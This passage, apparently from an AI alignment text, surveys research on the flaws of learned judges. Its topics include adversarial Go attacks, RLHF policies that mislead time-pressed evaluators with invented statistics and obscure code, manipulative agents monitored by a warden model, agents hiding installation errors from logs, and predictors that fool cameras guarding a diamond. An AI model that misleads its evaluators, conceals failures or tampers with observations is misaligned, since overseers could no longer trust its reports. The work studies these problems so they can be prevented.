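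The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples rather than the injuries in them. If so, the doubled search time overstates how much more robust it became. The team didn't rule out adversarial training, because the classifier was small and they had retrained it only once while collecting examples with the tool. The times in the table depend on who is searching and what they have been asked to find.

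### A weakness that machines found and people learned

In Go, recognising a failure is easy because the rules determine who won. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches through possible moves and uses a value network to estimate its chance of winning from each position, so its play depends on a learned judge. The adversary was trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could query KataGo's network but not read its weights.

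The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays much better than any human. With ten million search steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary isn't a strong player in general, and human amateurs beat it.

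Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. But after the adversary found it, a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from records of its games. The expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also beat a different program, Leela Zero, against which the adversary had won only 6.1% of games. This suggests the expert had understood a general strategy and could adapt it. People may therefore be much better at understanding a failure than at discovering it.

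Understanding the failure didn't make it easy to fix. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 steps per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 steps per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence for longer and tried two others. For one of the new defences, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo to beat it. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries defeated the defended programs. KataGo is superhuman when it uses about 64 or more search steps per move.

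| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The other adversaries still used ring attacks. The one that won 81% needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. This program also lost to ring attacks, so the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks.

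After nine rounds, the defended program beat every earlier adversary in the series but not new ones, which varied the size, position or contents of the ring. People hardly notice these differences and find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The program had apparently learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning what they had in common.

The Go results therefore count against the hope that fresh labels will steadily remove a judge's flaws. The labels were free and never wrong, the attacker could make only legal moves, and people could describe the flaw in a sentence. Retraining did make attacks harder, especially when the program searched more, and that may be enough for a judge that only has to last through one training run. These results go up to May 2024, and later defences may have done better.

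### Wrong answers that also convince people

An input found by attacking a network may fool people too. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for less than a tenth of a second and found that changes designed to fool several image classifiers also shifted people's answers. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat when neither showed one. People chose the picture altered to make a classifier label it a cat somewhat more often than chance. These effects are small, and nobody given a normal look at the panda photograph would call it a gibbon. But they suggest that people and networks share some weaknesses, and that people are easier to fool when they have little time.

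*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a language model against a flawed reward makes its wrong answers harder for people to recognise. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

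The researchers trained policies for the reading task with two reward models. One had learned from human ratings of similar arguments, and the other from users' comparisons of chatbot answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

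| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The largest increases were 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. The policies' actual accuracy barely improved. When the researchers rewarded policies for correctness itself, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed rewards, rather than training itself, therefore probably caused the increase.

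The trained policies invented statistics and chose quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. Their arguments were more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained policies' wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running a few simple tests. Some of these programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

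Evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The time limit forced them to depend heavily on the model's argument. Even before training, their decisions on the reading task were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After the model was trained with the task's own reward model, they were wrong 58.5% of the time.

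Once evaluators do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate. If each evaluator is right 41.5% of the time on every question, independently of the others, a majority of five is right only 34% of the time. Confidence ratings wouldn't have identified the bad labels either, because evaluators on the reading task accepted more wrong answers with full confidence after training than before.

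Across the three settings, 71–90% of evaluators made more errors after training, so a few unusually gullible people can't explain the result. But the programming evidence comes from ten students, and the increase in their errors only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues didn't test evaluators with more expertise or more time.

### A disputed training setup

Other researchers tried to build on the reading experiment and found serious problems in its published code. During training, the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the policy usually couldn't work out the correct answer. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward little except how convincing the argument sounded. In reruns of the original code, the policy learned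 to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

This matters because Wen and colleagues presented their setup as ordinary training that nobody had designed to produce misleading answers. The critics think the missing text is a bug that a company would want to fix before training a real product.

They then ran a corrected version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the story, switched to a newer model that could read long inputs, and had it reason before answering. The proxy score and the policy's accuracy now rose together. In a further run, they removed the story again but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. Leaving out the story therefore lowered accuracy a lot, but the older model, the lack of written reasoning, or both must also have contributed to the original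 decline.

The critics corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming setting they found a milder problem, where the length limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They said they would be somewhat surprised if such issues explained most of the effect there.

The original team replied that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They said they deliberately withheld the story from the task's own reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics object that the paper doesn't mention these choices. The objection seems fair, since readers need to know about them to judge how ordinary the training was.

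The critics offer no reason to doubt the human measurements, which show that evaluators with little time accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that standard training makes models misleading when the judge can check the facts. It is better evidence about judges that lack the information to check an answer and so can reward only how convincing it sounds. In a reading test, developers can fix this by giving the judge the story, but they have no such fix when a policy reports on a question nobody has answered yet. The bugs affect the programming result less, but its reward came from two hand-picked tests, not a learned judge.

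### Confident approval of faulty code

People can miss errors even when training hasn't made those errors more convincing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks. The instructions said these checks covered only basic functionality.

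Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Developers could drop outputs that labellers say they can't judge from the training data, but this wouldn't remove errors that labellers are confident about.

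Participants did at least one check beyond the automatic ones in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. But many of these checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Only 35 cases included a targeted check that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the revealing output but didn't realise what it meant. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose this defect, but a test with a cancelled charge would miss it.

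Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much a longer time limit would help.

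Feedback may help too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. More of their checks could have revealed the defect, and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, as may differences between tasks, which had success rates from 8% to 75%.

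Participants also seemed more alert just after an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the comparison is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, a judge or agent that is usually right will make its reviewers less watchful, and its rare failures will be harder to catch.

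These were small tasks with planted defects, and professional reviewers working on their own code might do better. But the researchers hadn't optimised the defects to get past reviewers, whereas a policy trained on reviewers' approval could learn which requirements they tend not to test.

### AI help with checking

AI systems can help people check outputs, but the form of the help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. On its own, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Participants recruited online were right 75.1% of the time on average, or 80.6% by majority vote.

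The fact-checker was less accurate than a majority vote of participants on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (60.5% compared with 71.3%). The researchers therefore accepted its confident verdicts and had people judge the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then varied how much of the fact-checker's output participants could see, with about 72 people in each group. On the 280 difficult sentences, seeing only the search results and quotations, without the verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not lower accuracy.

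Showing the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. But when it was wrong, participants did significantly worse than people with no help. Showing a verdict with a confidence level did similar harm. A bare verdict also seemed to lower accuracy when it was wrong, though not by a statistically significant amount. Showing two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed. The best combination used evidence alone for the difficult sentences and took a majority vote, which brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

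This benefit disappeared as participants gained practice. In a later round, unaided participants were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence level together now made participants less accurate. Advice that helps new labellers can mislead them once they are more skilled, so developers would have to keep testing it.

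Over-reliance is a particular problem for training because when labellers copy a fact-checker's wrong verdict, a reward model trained on their labels learns the error. The agreement between human and machine then looks like independent confirmation, although the human copied the machine. The sentences in this study also contained ordinary mistakes, not errors optimised to fool both the fact-checker and the labeller.

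AI critics, which read a program and point out possible bugs, give reviewers similar help. Jain and colleagues describe the record of CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic, as mixed. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. A critic that finds more of the real bugs also tends to invent more false ones. If reviewers can't tell the real bugs from the false ones, a more thorough critic may just give them more false leads.

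### An adviser against persuasion

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether warnings from a second model could help people resist manipulation by an AI agent. In a preregistered trial, 120 people each discussed four decisions with the agent, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the agent had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. For some participants, the second model read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. It couldn't block messages or see the agent's private reasoning.

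People made the choice the manipulative agent wanted 65.4% of the time without the adviser and 30.4% of the time with it. Some people would have made that choice anyway, so the first figure overstates how often manipulation worked, but the difference between the two doesn't have this problem. The adviser was a weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging for people who hope to supervise strong systems with weaker ones. The adviser's effect ranged from 45 percentage points for investments to 19 for hiring, where it wasn't statistically significant.

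The adviser also raised false alarms. When the agent was honest, people with the adviser made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. If a decision spoiled by a false alarm is as bad as a manipulated one, the adviser does more good than harm only when at least 20% of agents are manipulative. If a manipulated decision is ten times as bad, that threshold falls to about 2.4%. Some false alarms were fairly harmless. For instance, when an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder, warned users usually offered to share particular files instead of refusing to help.

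The manipulative agent in this trial followed a prompt and was not trained against the adviser. If training rewarded a policy for changing people's decisions while the adviser monitored it, the adviser would be another learned judge under optimisation pressure. Users who trusted the adviser might then take the absence of a warning as a sign that the agent was honest.

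## Would human-like concepts make a judge robust

Finding a judge's failures one at a time is slow, and people miss many of them. It would be better if the judge had the right concepts from the start. A judge with the right concept of a bug fix might not accept a fake one, however hard a policy was optimized to make it convincing.

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to hope that a judge would learn human-like concepts. According to the hypothesis, many different minds that learn from the same world will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. For example, the concept "tree" leaves out the positions of molecules and the exact pattern of the bark, because noise soon drowns out their effects on anything far away. It keeps the information that helps predict distant things, such as other trees. Any system that has to predict the world with limited memory would benefit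 from the same summary.

### Learning a concept and pointing to it

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, used this hypothesis to argue that ordinary training might produce an aligned AI. The argument has five steps:

1. A model that predicts people well enough must contain their values in some form, because values affect what people do. But the values may be hard to locate. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain them without having any part that stands for them. This is a conceptual point.
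2. Networks trained to predict often do have a simple internal marker for a complicated thing. A single neuron or direction may respond to trees, for example. This is an empirical observation.
3. Networks have such markers because things like trees are natural abstractions. This is an explanation that experiments could test.
4. Human values have a simple marker too. People have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of people should include them. This is an empirical prediction, and Wentworth gave it a 70% chance.
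5. If developers then train the network on data about what people want, it will use its ready-made concept of values, because that is the easiest way to fit the data. This is also an empirical prediction. Wentworth gave alignment by this route a 10–20% chance if the fourth step holds.

That comes to about 10% overall. Wentworth guessed about 5% for the long run, when the aligned system would have to design its own successors.

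The fourth step is less secure than the tree example suggests. The things people care about, such as friends and health, may be natural abstractions even if human values are not. A judge that had concepts of these things but not of human values would know what health is but not how much of it people would trade for something else.

The fifth step requires data good enough for the network to pick out the concept of values, but not so informative that the network learns to predict the annotators' mistakes instead. Suppose that in 1% of comparisons the worse answer looks better, and annotators choose it 90% of the time. In these cases, a model of the annotators gives the worse answer a 90% chance of being chosen, while a model of what is actually better gives it 10%. Each such comparison favours the model of the annotators by about 2.5 bits on average. If that model takes 1,000 more bits to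 specify than the ready-made concept, it becomes the better explanation after about 40,000 comparisons in total. InstructGPT's annotators produced at least five times as many.

Noise in the annotators' choices widens the window. If annotators chose the better-looking answer only 60% of the time, the switch would take about 850,000 comparisons. But noisy data also makes it harder to distinguish the concept of values from similar concepts. Wentworth acknowledged that the window may not exist.

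Wentworth expected developers to try various training objectives and keep the systems that seemed to behave well. The main risk is that this selects for systems that look aligned, whether or not they are. The experiments with human evaluators make that risk more concrete, since people under time pressure accepted more wrong answers from a model after it had been trained against a flawed reward.

### When one mind's concept carries over to another

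Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a more precise account of when two minds must share a concept. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. It is a natural latent over several parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, the parts are independent, so learning about one tells you nothing more about the others.
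- Redundancy: you can still recover the latent after dropping any one part. The theorem uses a stricter version in which each part alone is enough, but with two parts the versions are the same.

The temperature of a gas is a good example. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about a distant one.

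A coin's bias is another, if we flip the coin 2,000 times and treat each batch of 1,000 flips as a part. If you know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, learning that the first batch had 720 heads doesn't change your prediction for the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. If you don't know the bias, either batch lets you estimate it to within about 1.5 percentage points, so you can lose one batch and still recover the bias approximately. Single flips would be too small to be parts, because one flip reveals very little about the bias.

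Wentworth and Lorell measure the error for a simpler summary, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. They start by assuming every bias is equally likely. After seeing the second batch, an observer has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the first, where 1 bit would be complete ignorance. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 3 percentage points of fair. Their theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side.

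The general theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each has a latent that makes the parts independent, but the latents may otherwise differ. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, so she can calculate it from either part and always get the same answer. Once Bob's latent is fixed, the two parts vary independently, and so do her two calculations. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is determined by every latent that makes the two parts independent. Bob could use the first part as his latent, because once it is fixed it can't vary with the second. Alice's latent must then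 be a function of the first part alone. Bob could also use the second part, so her latent must be a function of that too.

If "working bug fix" is a natural latent over ordinary code and its effects, then a network that makes the same predictions about them as people do, using latents that explain how the code and effects are related, must contain enough information to determine whether a fix works. Developers would still have to find that information and translate it into terms people can use. But natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't show that human values are one.

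### Whether networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that separately trained networks already share many concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. It suggests three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks favour simple solutions.

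Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared on both lists. Better language models had more overlap with vision models, but the highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

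Part of the apparent convergence on other measures came from how researchers calculated similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wide networks score higher by chance, and deep networks offer more layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs and measuring how similar unrelated data would look. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and one measure of its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by overlap between nearest neighbours.

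The overlap, however, seems to reflect mostly broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more candidates, the vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while the language model matched its caption to others about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Longer captions brought vision and language models closer, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

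Some similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). These scores come from an overall similarity measure of the kind that Gröger and colleagues found needed correcting, so the exact gap may be unreliable.

Researchers still disagree about what converges. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the conflicting results to differences in how strict the tests were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that earlier studies of local versus overall similarity also varied what they compared, so they can't show that local neighbourhoods are what networks share.

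Agreeing with humans on broad categories helps a judge but is not enough, because the judge must also distinguish a real bug fix from a convincing fake in the same category. Comparisons of human and model concepts also mostly use ordinary images and text, while optimisation produces unusual images and text.

### Where the guarantee stops

Even complete agreement on ordinary data wouldn't make a concept safe to optimise. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the observations, and it averages errors under those probabilities, which an optimiser changes.

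Suppose one judge estimates the coin's bias from a first batch of 1,000 flips and another from a second batch of 1,000. On ordinary data, their estimates differ by at least 10 percentage points less than once in 100,000 times. But an optimiser that can set the result of every flip can make the first batch all heads and the second all tails, so that one judge estimates that the coin always lands heads and the other that it never does. Both judges tracked the same natural latent until the optimiser broke the link between the batches.

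We could reject any data where the batches disagree. The optimiser would then have to fake both batches, which is more work, but it could still do so by placing all 2,000 coins heads up. Both judges would agree that the coin is heavily biased, even if it is fair.

A learned concept of a diamond has the same weakness. It may sort every stone in a jeweller's shop correctly and still give its highest score to something no person would call a diamond, which is the kind of input a grader optimiser looks for. Sorting the stones only requires the concept to put each one on the correct side of a boundary, but the result of a search for the highest score also depends on how the concept scores every other object the search can reach.

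To close the gap, the translation between the human concept and the judge's concept would have to stay accurate under every distribution the optimiser could produce. That is as demanding as the earlier requirement that a score's average error stay small under every policy, and ordinary test data can't show that either requirement is met.

Developers could instead restrict the optimiser. A quantiliser, for example, limits how much optimisation can increase the frequency of cases where the two concepts disagree. This makes a slightly wrong concept safer to use, but it also makes the optimiser less likely to find unusually good plans.

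### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Work on image classifiers offers a way to write down the missing condition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if

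average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) the attacker can reach ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

where δ is any change the attacker may make. Suppose a faint texture has an average of 0.9 and the shape of an ear has 0.6. If an invisible change can lower the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.1, their worst-case averages are −0.6 and 0.5. Ordinary training prefers the texture because it predicts better, although an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong answer.

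Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

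| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, every dog might have the label "cat", so a classifier that relied on what people see would call dogs cats in the test and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier must have learned mainly from the tiny alterations, so these contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

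This is awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the photographs contain information that helps networks make predictions but that people don't use. The two conditions for a natural latent don't obviously exclude such patterns. For example, a faint texture that runs through a whole photograph might be recoverable from almost any patch of it. The conditions concern how information is spread through ordinary data, but robustness also depends on how easily someone can fake that information.

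Networks that converge may share brittle patterns as well as human-like concepts. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered images, and the kinds that learned the most from them were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network. If several judges share brittle patterns, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Not all adversarial examples rely on predictive but brittle patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's particular weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the brittle patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. A judge may both rely on brittle patterns and have blind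 spots, and human-like concepts would not necessarily remove the blind spots.

The condition for robust usefulness has the right form for a judge, but it is much harder to apply to a judge than to an image classifier. In the image experiments, the perturbation δ is too small to change what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. A policy can rewrite its whole answer, which may turn a bad answer into a good one. Checking the condition would then require someone to determine the true value of every answer the policy could write, and developers who could do that wouldn't need the judge.

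### Gradients that look meaningful

A classifier's gradient shows which changes to an image would raise a given score fastest. It usually looks like noise, but when the classifier has been trained on adversarial examples, it tends to highlight things people recognise, which could be a sign that the classifier has learned more human-like concepts.

Ilyas and colleagues explain the change with a mathematical model in which each class follows a normal distribution. Suppose one feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a variance of 1, while another has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1 and a variance of 0.001. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second feature, where people would hardly notice the difference between classes. Adversarial training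 has roughly the same effect as increasing the variances. If it added 1 to both, the weights would be about 0.5 and 0.1, and the gradient would point mostly along the first feature, where the difference is obvious.

Robust training can make gradients more meaningful, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that the reverse also holds, so that a model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful to people will be robust. They presented their work as a step towards aligning machine vision with human vision. People can't write down how they recognise a cat, so developers convey it through labelled examples. The resulting classifier agrees with people in most cases, but an attacker looks for the cases where it disagrees. Developers face the same difficulty when they try to align a model with human values.

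Their defence took some inspiration from the human eye, which sees an object at many resolutions as it moves. The classifier receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour. It then combines predictions from several of its layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves earlier layers predicting dog. CrossMax, the rule for combining these predictions, limits the influence of any single overconfident layer.

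Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to 78% and 51%, both better than the previous best results. When they optimised an image from scratch to raise the score for a class, they got a recognisable picture of that class.

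In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) later found the defence much less robust than claimed. They trained it with its published code and attacked it in several ways. The table gives its accuracy on 100 test images. Each gradient attack after the first builds on the previous one.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
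| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attack suite, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack developed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and other standard improvements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with another lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. The defence had mostly hidden the useful gradients from the standard attacks, because its randomness and CrossMax made the score change so erratically that an attacker following the local slope got stuck. In a separate check, the researchers built a version of the classifier to have an adversarial example near every image, and the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

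The first version of the evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found it, and the numbers above come from the corrected version. Those numbers don't cover the adversarially trained models, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released them.

The defence produced meaningful gradients despite its low robustness, so such gradients are poor evidence of robustness. Some successful attacks looked meaningful, such as a change that made a cat look slightly more like a dog, but others didn't. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had meaningful gradients and low robustness.

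Developers could run a similar check on a reward model by searching for the text it scores highest and reading the result. The released models that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers fail this check. But passing it shows only that one search ended at a sensible answer, and a different search may still find a bad answer with a high score.

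## Judging the state of the world instead of its appearance

Even a judge that understands perfectly what counts as a bug fix can evaluate only the information it receives. If it receives a log or a written report, a policy can raise its score by changing that record without fixing the bug. Several proposals therefore have the judge evaluate what is actually happening, as represented by a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions.

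### Feedback from people who see only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a policy that sees the whole situation and a human rater who sees only part of it. The rater reads a log and scores it by the average value of the situations that could have produced it. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard training then favours the policy whose logs look best to the rater, which may not be the policy that performs best.

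In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1, and both together are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation lowers the total to −4, or to −5 if the agent suppresses the error message. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there (worth 1) or hidden a failed CUDA installation (worth −5).

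The table compares two cases. In case A, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In case B, it installs successfully 10% of the time, and the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

| Plan after installing the drivers | True value, A | Apparent value, A | True value, B | Apparent value, B |
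|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, training selects the agent that hides errors, because a silent log looks better than a visible failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. With these values, training no longer favors hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6. But in case B, suspicion causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping leaves a silent log, so to show that it has nothing to hide, it attempts an installation that will probably fail.

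The general definitions use two average errors, how much the evaluator overestimates a policy's outcomes and how much they underestimate them. Compared with a truly optimal policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation and a higher apparent value, and overjustification if it has less underestimation and a lower true value. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, any policy that isn't truly optimal but that training prefers to one that is must show at least one of the two. This follows because apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The preferred policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

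Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what evaluators believe when they see a log. In four small tests, this correction produced the best policy three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in case A because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so developers cannot learn by comparing logs how much the evaluator values each version. They would need another source for that information, possibly the AI system itself.

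### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, poses this problem using the example of a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. A predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking result. Those actions might keep the diamond safe, but they might also replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. Adding cameras makes tampering harder, but the system then searches for ways to get round those too.

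The predictor must represent such tampering in some form to predict the resulting footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They want to train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People could then reject a bad plan without understanding how it works.

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and translates it into human terms. A human simulator takes the predicted footage and predicts what a person watching it would believe. The two agree whenever people are right, including on every correctly labelled training example. They differ when the footage would fool a person, which is when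 people need the reporter. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, just as they favour a model of the annotators over a concept of what is actually better.

Natural latents give a reason to expect that the predictor's state contains the answer, but the reporter could still learn to give a different one.

### Three ways to train an honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues test training strategies with a game. A "builder" proposes a strategy, and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. One counterexample is enough to reject the strategy, because the researchers want a method that works however the predictor reasons.

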